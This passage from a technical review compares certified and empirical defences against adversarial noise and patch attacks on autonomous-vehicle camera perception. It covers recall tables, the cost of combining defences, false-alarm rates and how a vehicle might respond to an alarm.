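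The same pedestrian may appear in dozens of these halves. ObjectSeeker therefore discards a box if more than 60% of it lies inside a box from the full image, and merges the duplicates that remain. The proof accounts for false boxes that an attacker might create to get a correct box discarded.

Certified recall is the share of all real objects for which the proof succeeds. The table gives results for one small patch far from the object, close to it, or on it. KITTI is the only driving dataset of the three.

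| Defence and dataset | Far away | Close | On the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard, PASCAL VOC | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| ObjectSeeker, PASCAL VOC | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| DetectorGuard, COCO | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| ObjectSeeker, COCO | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| DetectorGuard, KITTI | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% |

The last column matters most for a doctored sign or a patterned jacket. On KITTI, DetectorGuard could give no guarantee for about 98% of objects when the patch was on the object. Xiang and Mittal point out that the measure is strict, because an object counts only if the attack fails at every patch position, and that many of the objects are small. Both points are fair, but small objects matter in driving because they can include distant pedestrians.

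In these tests, ObjectSeeker's guarantee for a certified object was only that it would return a box with the right label that overlapped the object, however slightly. That might be enough to make a car brake, but not to measure the distance accurately. The recall figures also don't cover false detections, so a patch could still make the car brake for something that isn't there.

On clean KITTI images, DetectorGuard lowered average precision only slightly, from 93.1% to 92.4%. Processing took 56 ms per image with two graphics cards, or about 101 ms with one. Its false positive rate was 1.7%, which would mean about 31 false alarms a minute at 30 frames a second if it judged every frame separately. ObjectSeeker lowered average precision on COCO by about one point, but it has to run the object detector on every half-image. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues surveyed 17 defences in *Certifiably Robust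 Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* and rated ObjectSeeker's computing requirements as large.

### What a joint proof would have to handle

All these patch certificates assume that pixels outside the patch do not change. A joint certificate would have to allow a patch anywhere in the image and a change of up to ε in every other pixel. Proving the two cases separately would not be enough, because an attacker could combine them.

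In principle, PatchCleanser's proof can be extended to cover noise and a patch together by treating the noisy image as the "clean" one. The proof then works if the classifier gives the right label for every pair of masks under every permitted noise pattern. Randomised smoothing could guarantee the right label under noise if the certified radius around each double-masked image exceeded the length of the noise.

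The combined method would have the weaknesses of both. The radius would still be far too small to cover noise of 4/255 on a 1280×720 image. With 1,000 noisy copies for each of 36 masks, even a clean picture would need 36,000 runs of the classifier, which would take about three minutes at the undefended transformer's speed in the PatchCURE tests.

Bound propagation, a more direct method, gives each pixel a range of possible values and calculates the resulting range for every neuron, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for any other, the image is certified.

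A neuron that subtracts pixel b from pixel a outputs 0.5 when a is 0.8 and b is 0.3. With noise of up to 4/255 on each pixel, the output lies between 0.47 and 0.53. If a patch also covers b, b can have any value from 0 to 1, and the output can lie anywhere from −0.22 to 0.82. The same calculation handles both attacks, but it has to be repeated for every patch position. The ranges also tend to widen in each layer, because the method assumes that all neurons can reach their extreme values at once, even when no single image could make them do so.

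Xiang and colleagues write that bound propagation came from work on full-image noise, and they list one defence, from 2019, that uses it against patches. On CIFAR-10, that defence certified 51.9% of images against a patch covering 0.4% of the picture, with a clean accuracy of 65.8%. PatchCleanser certified 94.3%, with a clean accuracy of 99.0%. Training the older method on ImageNet took too much computation to be feasible, so including full-image noise in the ranges it propagates would not yet yield a usable certificate for street scenes.

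Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that no single mechanism can address all adversarial threats. This is a judgement about existing defences for image classifiers and does not prove that a joint certificate is impossible. The obstacles described above are loose bounds and long computing times, and better methods could reduce both.

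### The case for certificates in vehicles

Xiang and colleagues argue that defences without a proof are unsuitable for vehicles, where an unexpected failure is intolerable, and they hope that certificates will become a standard for vehicle makers. Adaptive attacks have bypassed patch removers and attack detectors without proofs, which supports this argument. But even an attacker who reads PatchCleanser's code cannot lower its certified accuracy without using an attack outside the set its proof covers.

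A certificate covers only a defined set of attacks, and an attack on a road can easily fall outside it. According to a survey of these defences, most certificates cover one small patch, most apply only to image classification, and the accurate ones need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model. None extends to the whole chain from camera to steering. A patch that covers 32×32 pixels grows to 64×64 when the car halves its distance to it. Even with masks adjusted to the patch size, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 62.1% for the smaller patch and 46.1% for the larger.

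At present, these limits seem to rule out this defence for a vehicle's main object detector. A guarantee that covers only 2.1% of road objects would not justify relying on the system, especially with a false alarm every two seconds.

Reading signs is a more promising use. Xiang and Mittal suggest passing each detected sign to a separate robust classifier, which would work on a small crop instead of the whole street. A sticker covers the same share of the sign at any distance, so its growth in the image is less of a problem. PatchCURE's fastest version could process about 190 crops a second on the hardware used in its tests. But a 10 cm square sticker covers 1.8% of a 75 cm square crop, close to the 2% in the main tests. The object detector would also have to find the sign first, and noise across the whole image would still void the guarantee.

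## One defence or several

A vehicle maker who wants protection against both attacks can use one method for both, run two specialised methods on every frame, or add a first stage that identifies the attack and selects a matching defence. The best choice may depend on the perception model and the attack detector.

### One shared method

A shared method is the simplest to run because the vehicle does not need to identify which attack it faces, and a jointly trained model takes no longer per image than an ordinary one. The shared method is less accurate than specialised models, by about five points in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments.

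Developers cannot rely on training against noise to protect a model from patches as well. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) notes that a model certified against one kind of bounded noise has low robustness to patches. *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* (2021) criticises earlier work on multiple attacks because joint training is hard to extend. If a new kind of attack appears, developers may have to retrain the whole model and check that it still withstands the old ones.

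### Two specialists on every frame

The second design runs two object detectors side by side, one specialised for noise and one for patches. Each can be optimised for its own type of attack alone, and developers can replace one without changing the other. But if each detector takes 50 ms, running both requires either twice the hardware or 100 ms per frame.

The car also has to combine the two models' outputs. If it accepts every object that either model reports, an attacker can hide a pedestrian only by fooling both, but a false object from either model can make the car brake. If it accepts only objects that both report, false objects become rarer, but fooling one model is enough to hide a pedestrian. The first rule is safer for pedestrians. It does not work when the models read a sign differently, because the car cannot obey both "stop" and "speed limit 80", and the disagreement does not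 show which model is right.

### Selecting a defence by attack type

*Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness* (Maini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents the third design, PROTECTOR, which first classifies the type of attack and then passes the image to a model trained against that type. On MNIST and CIFAR10, it beat earlier adversarial training by over 5% against an attacker who could choose among noise, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ attacks.

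An attacker could also try to fool the first stage, but Maini and colleagues argue that this involves a trade-off. To send an image to the wrong specialist, the attacker has to make the attack resemble the kind that specialist was trained to withstand, which leaves less freedom to fool the specialist.

Gated batch normalisation puts the selection inside a single network. Ordinary batch normalisation rescales each feature x using the mean μ and variance σ² of that feature in the training data:

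x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ξ)

The small constant ξ prevents division by zero. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, found that clean images and different attacks produce different means and variances. They therefore keep separate statistics for clean images, noise, ℓ₁ attacks and ℓ₂ attacks. At each such layer a small network, the gate, estimates how likely each type is and mixes the four results:

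x̂ = g₀x̂₀ + g₁x̂₁ + g₂x̂₂ + g₃x̂₃

Suppose a feature has the value 5. The clean statistics (mean 1, standard deviation 2) rescale it to 2.0, and the noise statistics (mean 3, standard deviation 4) rescale it to 0.5. If the gate weights the noise value by 0.9 and the clean value by 0.1, the result is 0.65. If it reverses the weights, the result is 1.85, so the following layers receive a value almost three times as large.

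On CIFAR10, the gated model classified 48.7% of images correctly under every attack tried, compared with 37.9% for the best earlier method. The gated model's accuracy on clean images was 80.7%, nine points below the undefended model's. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection of small photographs, the gated model reached 38.9% under attack and lost 10.8 points on clean images.

The gated model also scored 49.9% under noise alone, while a model trained only on noise scored 42.1%. The noise-only model would normally do better here, so either the separate statistics improve training or the attacks on the gated model were too weak. Liu and colleagues tried to rule out the second explanation with attacks that use no gradients, attacks on the gate itself and attacks computed through a branch the attacker chooses. They report about the same robustness each time, and suggest that an attacker would struggle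 to fool the gates in every layer at once.

Neither team tested patches. A patch and faint noise look so different that a first stage might easily tell them apart under ordinary conditions. But the attack detectors trained on examples lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar patches, and a router trained the same way could have the same weakness.

### What a wrong selection costs

Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, trained specialists and joint models on CIFAR10. Their attacks were full-image noise and small rotations with shifts. The table gives the percentage of images each model classified correctly. In the "either" column, the attacker uses whichever method works on each image. In the last column, the attacker rotates and shifts the image, then adds noise.

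| Trained against | Clean | Noise | Rotation and shift | Either | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.7 | 0.0 | 25.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Noise | 84.9 | 53.0 | 18.5 | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| Rotation and shift | 94.9 | 0.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Whichever is worse | 84.7 | 50.7 | 77.4 | 49.9 | 14.3 |
| Both together only | 82.8 | 39.8 | 68.0 | 38.6 | 19.4 |
| Each alone and both together, at random | 83.7 | 49.5 | 76.0 | 49.2 | 35.3 |

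Rowe and colleagues did not build a router, but their figures show how accurate one would have to be. If it selects the right specialist for a share q of the attacked images, its accuracy is roughly:

accuracy = q · (right specialist) + (1 − q) · (wrong specialist)

If the router recognises a fraction q of noisy images, accuracy on them is q × 53.0% + (1 − q) × 0%. The joint model in the fourth row scores 50.7%, so the router has to recognise about 96% of noisy images to match it. For rotated images, it needs to recognise about 93%. An attacker who could always send noisy images to the rotation specialist would reduce accuracy on them to zero. These figures are estimates, because they assume that selection errors are unrelated to how hard an image is, and because the noise specialist is a published model from earlier work.

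Routing helps most on clean images. The rotation specialist classifies 94.9% of them correctly, ten points more than the joint model. Even if the router wrongly sent 5% of clean images to the noise specialist, overall clean accuracy would be about 94.4%. A wrong selection therefore does much less harm on a clean frame than on an attacked one, and it disrupts driving less than an alarm that makes the car brake.

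### Noise and a patch in the same image

A router has to choose one specialist, but an attacker can use two methods at once. Under the combined attack in the table, the noise specialist gets 3.5% right and the rotation specialist gets 0%, so even a perfect router would have no good choice.

Tramèr and Boneh's combined attacker had to divide a fixed budget between the two methods. Rowe and colleagues consider this limit unrealistic and allow both at full strength. The joint model's accuracy then falls from 49.9% to 14.3%. Adding combined attacks to the training mix raises it to 35.3% but lowers accuracy on clean images by one point. Surprisingly, training only on combined attacks does worse, at 19.4%, so the variety in the mix seems to help.

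The paper also analyses artificial data like that of Tramèr and Boneh, with one strong feature and many weak ones. It proves that no linear classifier does better than guessing on this data if the attacker can both add noise and move the strong feature to enough other positions. Deeper networks may do better.

There is less evidence about patches combined with noise. *PBCAT* reports no test with full-image noise, and Kumar and Agarwal added only random noise to their patched images. The rotation results suggest that optimised noise with a patch could do far more harm than separate tests would predict, but how much more is unknown for every defence compared below.

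Someone who can write noise into the camera feed can also draw a patch there, so combining the two takes no more access than noise alone. The combination also weakens PROTECTOR's argument that an attacker faces a trade-off in fooling the router, because that argument assumes one type of attack per image. The attacker could add a conspicuous sticker as a decoy, so that the router selects the patch specialist while the noise causes the errors.

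A patch remover followed by a noise-trained object detector would at least address both the patch and the noise. But the remover would have to find the patch, and the attacker may have designed the noise to hide it.

### Counting false alarms

For attack detectors, the problem with running several is the number of false alarms. At 20 frames a second, a camera records 72,000 frames an hour. With a false positive rate of 5%, the number of false alarms is:

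72,000 × 0.05 = 3,600 an hour

A second attack detector with the same rate, making independent errors, raises the share of clean frames that trigger at least one alarm:

1 − (1 − 0.05)² = 9.75%, or 7,020 an hour

The total would stay at 3,600 if both attack detectors always made their false alarms on the same frames, and would rise to 7,200 if they never did. If both react to low sun, the total would fall somewhere in between.

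If two detectors make independent errors, each can flag only 1 − √0.95, or about 2.5%, of clean frames to keep the combined false-alarm rate at 5%. This requires a stricter threshold, so each detector misses more attacks. A detector with an AUC of 0.95 would catch about 64% of attacks instead of about 75%, assuming its scores for clean and attacked frames follow bell curves of equal width.

Requiring both detectors to flag a frame would cut false alarms to 0.25% of frames, or 180 an hour. But if one is designed for noise and the other for patches, they will rarely both flag a real attack.

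Another option is to wait until the same attack detector flags three frames in a row. With independent errors, this would leave very few false alarms:

72,000 × 0.05³ = 9 an hour

Even that would mean almost 3,300 false alarms a year for a car driven one hour a day. The real number would probably be much higher, because neighbouring frames are not independent. The car barely moves between frames, so the glare, wet road or dirty lens that caused the first false alarm is still in view.

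Suppose that after one false alarm, the next frame has an 80% chance of another. If 5% of frames still trigger false alarms overall, they come in runs averaging five frames, with 720 runs an hour. 64% of these runs (0.8 × 0.8) last at least three frames, so the rule would leave about 460 separate alarms an hour, or one every eight seconds.

Attackers can also exploit the rule. In the AD² tests, acoustic blur on only every fourth frame badly disrupted Transfuser's driving. Such an attack would never cause three flagged frames in a row unless the detector also flagged the clean frames between them. Counting flags over a longer period would catch it, but would let more false alarms through.

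The tests described in earlier sections are far too small to show that false alarms are rare enough. To establish with 95% confidence that they occur less than once per 100 hours, a team would need about 300 hours of clean driving with no false alarms. That driving would have to include night, rain and low sun.

### When one defence disturbs another

A vehicle could also use several defences in sequence, but one may undo the effect of another. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) identifies two causes. A later defence may remove something that an earlier one relies on, or overwrite the earlier one's changes.

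Watermarking is their clearest example of the first cause. A model's owner can train it to respond in a particular way to certain altered images, then use those responses to prove ownership. Adversarial training suppresses these responses, which weakens the watermark. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, looked for settings that would preserve both and found no satisfactory balance. But Duddu and colleagues also cite a case where the two worked together because the watermark images contained stronger changes than those used in adversarial training. So the outcome can depend on the relative strength of the changes each defence uses.

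A common rule of thumb is to place defences at different stages, such as one in the training data and one in the training method. On 30 new combinations, this rule predicted whether two defences would work together with a balanced accuracy of 36%, which is worse than guessing. Checking for the two causes of conflict had a balanced accuracy of 86%. These combinations mostly paired defences against different risks, such as theft and privacy leaks, so the percentages do not apply to camera defences.

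The same reasoning still suggests where camera defences might clash. A median blur applied before an attack detector could erase the fine noise the detector is meant to detect. It could also cause false alarms in AD², which has learned to classify blurred images as attacks. A patch remover that fills in part of a sign leaves a smooth area that a later check might flag as tampering. If the remover erases a real pedestrian in one frame but not the next, a check between frames could wrongly flag the change as an attack.

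The vehicle can avoid some of these conflicts by sending the original image to the attack detector and the cleaned copy to the perception model, so that neither defence changes the other's input. This adds no delay if the two defences run in parallel, but it does not help if the cleaning harms the perception model.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) measured that kind of harm in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. They tested nine defences that adjust the image or the model while the model is running, several of them on top of a model already trained against noise. On CIFAR10, four of the nine made a robust model less robust. One of the four, which cleans the image, lowered accuracy under noise from 49.3% to 43.8%, although the paper that introduced it had reported 52.65%. The other three lowered it by between 1.0 and 2.0 points.

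One of the original tests shows how such a conflict can go unnoticed. The inventors attacked the robust model without the extra defence, then tested the combination on the resulting images. Whenever the attack failed, their software returned the clean image. Most of the test images were therefore clean, and the combination scored 60.9%, compared with 53.9% for the robust model alone. When Croce and colleagues used attacked images throughout, the combination scored 52.2%.

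The nine defences took between 2 and 518 times as long as the model alone. The image cleaner in the first example took 40 times as long, so a model that needs 10 ms would need 400 ms, the length of eight frames at 20 frames a second. The tests show that developers need to attack a model and its defences together. Because all of the tests used noise, they do not show whether a patch remover would also weaken a noise-trained model.

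Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025), in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, report better results for stacked defences on driving images. They filter the images from a mid-range and a long-range camera, use a model trained to give less extreme confidence scores, and keep the output of whichever camera is more certain. They then decide the final result by a vote over five to seven frames. Each added layer lowered the share of successful attacks, from 37.4% without a defence to 18.2% with all layers. An attack designed against the stack succeeded in 26.4% of cases.

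This is weak evidence about how the layers interact. The team added them in only one order, so an early filter may have reduced the benefit of a later layer unnoticed. The detailed results mostly concern rain, glare and dirt, and the physical test had only 15 cases. The selection rule is also risky, because a successful attack can make a model confidently wrong, and the rule would then choose the attacked camera. Processing takes 16.6 ms, but the vote can delay a decision by 167 to 233 ms. At 50 km/h, the car travels 2.3 to 3.2 m in that time.

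### What the vehicle does after an alarm

The least disruptive response is to ignore the flagged frame and continue from the last trusted one. This is almost harmless for a single frame, because a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s moves only 7.5 cm in 50 ms. Over one second, the pedestrian moves 1.5 m and the car almost 14 m, so predictions from old frames quickly become unsafe. Ignoring frames can also help the attacker. A car at 50 km/h takes 3.6 seconds to reach a stop sign 50 m away, and if it discards every frame that shows the sticker, it never detects the sign.

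Relying on other sensors is better if the vehicle has them. Lidar or radar can confirm that something solid is ahead, but neither can read the colour of a traffic light. A stored map can confirm that a junction has a stop sign, but it may be out of date, and it is the only one of these checks available to a camera-only car.

Slowing down gives the car more time for either response. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 14 m to stop from 50 km/h and 5 m from 30 km/h, not counting reaction time. A full stop removes most of the danger from an obstacle ahead, but a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit by traffic from behind.

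A fixed rule to stop after every alarm would also give attackers an easier target, because they would only have to set off the attack detector rather than make the object detector miss a pedestrian. A patch that fools only one of two perception models fails as a hiding attack, but it creates the disagreement that a consistency check is designed to detect. Someone could put such a patch beside a motorway and stop every passing car that uses the same check. Repeated false alarms might also lead drivers or engineers to turn the attack detector off, which would leave cars undefended against a real attack.

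How strongly the car responds should therefore depend on how reliable the alarm is. With hundreds of false alarms an hour, the car can do little more than skip a frame or give the camera less weight. Slowing down is reasonable if the alarm persists or another sensor contradicts the camera. The car should stop only on stronger grounds, such as losing a reliable view of the road altogether, and it should choose a safe place to do so. This makes a single printed pattern less likely to stop traffic, although an attacker can still cause trouble.

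### Which defences have faced which attacks

Chattopadhyay and colleagues matched defences to the attacks and datasets on which they work best. For a vehicle maker, the missing tests matter as much. In the next table, "untested" means that no study discussed here ran that test, and "proof" means that a certificate covers a stated share of images or objects. For median blur and DiffPIR, the loss of accuracy on clean images is a rough estimate from the distance tests under almost harmless random noise.

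| Defence | Digital noise | Digital patch | Printed patch | Adaptive test | Cost on clean images | Time per image | Driving data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | Yes | Yes | Untested | Untested | Far vehicles seem about 2 m too close | About 20 ms | Yes |
| DiffPIR | Yes | Yes | Untested | Untested | Far vehicles seem about 5 m too close | 1–2 s | Yes |
| Patch removers (SAC, Jedi, PAD) | Untested | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 to 3.9 points of AP50 for SAC and Jedi | 44 ms to 30 s | Some street scenes |
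| Edge comparison | Yes | Untested | Untested | Yes | 5% false alarms | 50 ms | Yes |
| Box and mask comparison | Yes | Untested | One sign | Noise only | False alarm rate unknown | 50 ms | Yes |
| AD² | Yes | Untested | Untested | Untested | No false alarms in 1,780 pairs | 0.16 ms per pair | Simulated |
| PercepGuard | Untested | Yes | On a screen or projected | Yes | Up to 5% false alarms | No comparable figure | Yes |
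| PBCAT | Untested | Yes | Four videos of clothing | Yes | 0.8 points of AP50 | No added time | No |
| MA²T | Yes | Untested | Untested | Yes | 0.20–0.35 m of path error | No added time | Yes |
| Gated batch normalisation | Yes | Untested | Untested | Yes | 9.0 points of accuracy | No comparable figure | No |
| PatchCleanser | Untested | Proof | Untested | Proof | 0.9 points of accuracy | 672 ms | No |
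| DetectorGuard | Untested | Proof | Untested | Proof | 0.7 points of AP, 1.7% false alarms | 56–101 ms | Yes |
| Stack by Joshi and colleagues | No separate result | No separate result | 15 physical cases | Yes | No comparable figure | 16.6 ms plus voting | Yes |

Of the defences in the table, only median blur, DiffPIR and the box and mask comparison have separate results for noise and some kind of patch. Median blur and DiffPIR have not been tested against an adaptive attacker. The box and mask comparison has, but only with noise, and its patch evidence comes from one printed sign. So none of the defences in the table has been shown to withstand adaptive versions of both attacks.

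A defence marked "yes" or "proof" can still perform poorly, as median blur does against stickers and DetectorGuard does against patches on the object itself.

The missing digital tests, such as PGD on PBCAT, would be easy to run. Testing printed patches in traffic would take much more work, because a team would have to repeat each test at different distances, speeds and times of day.
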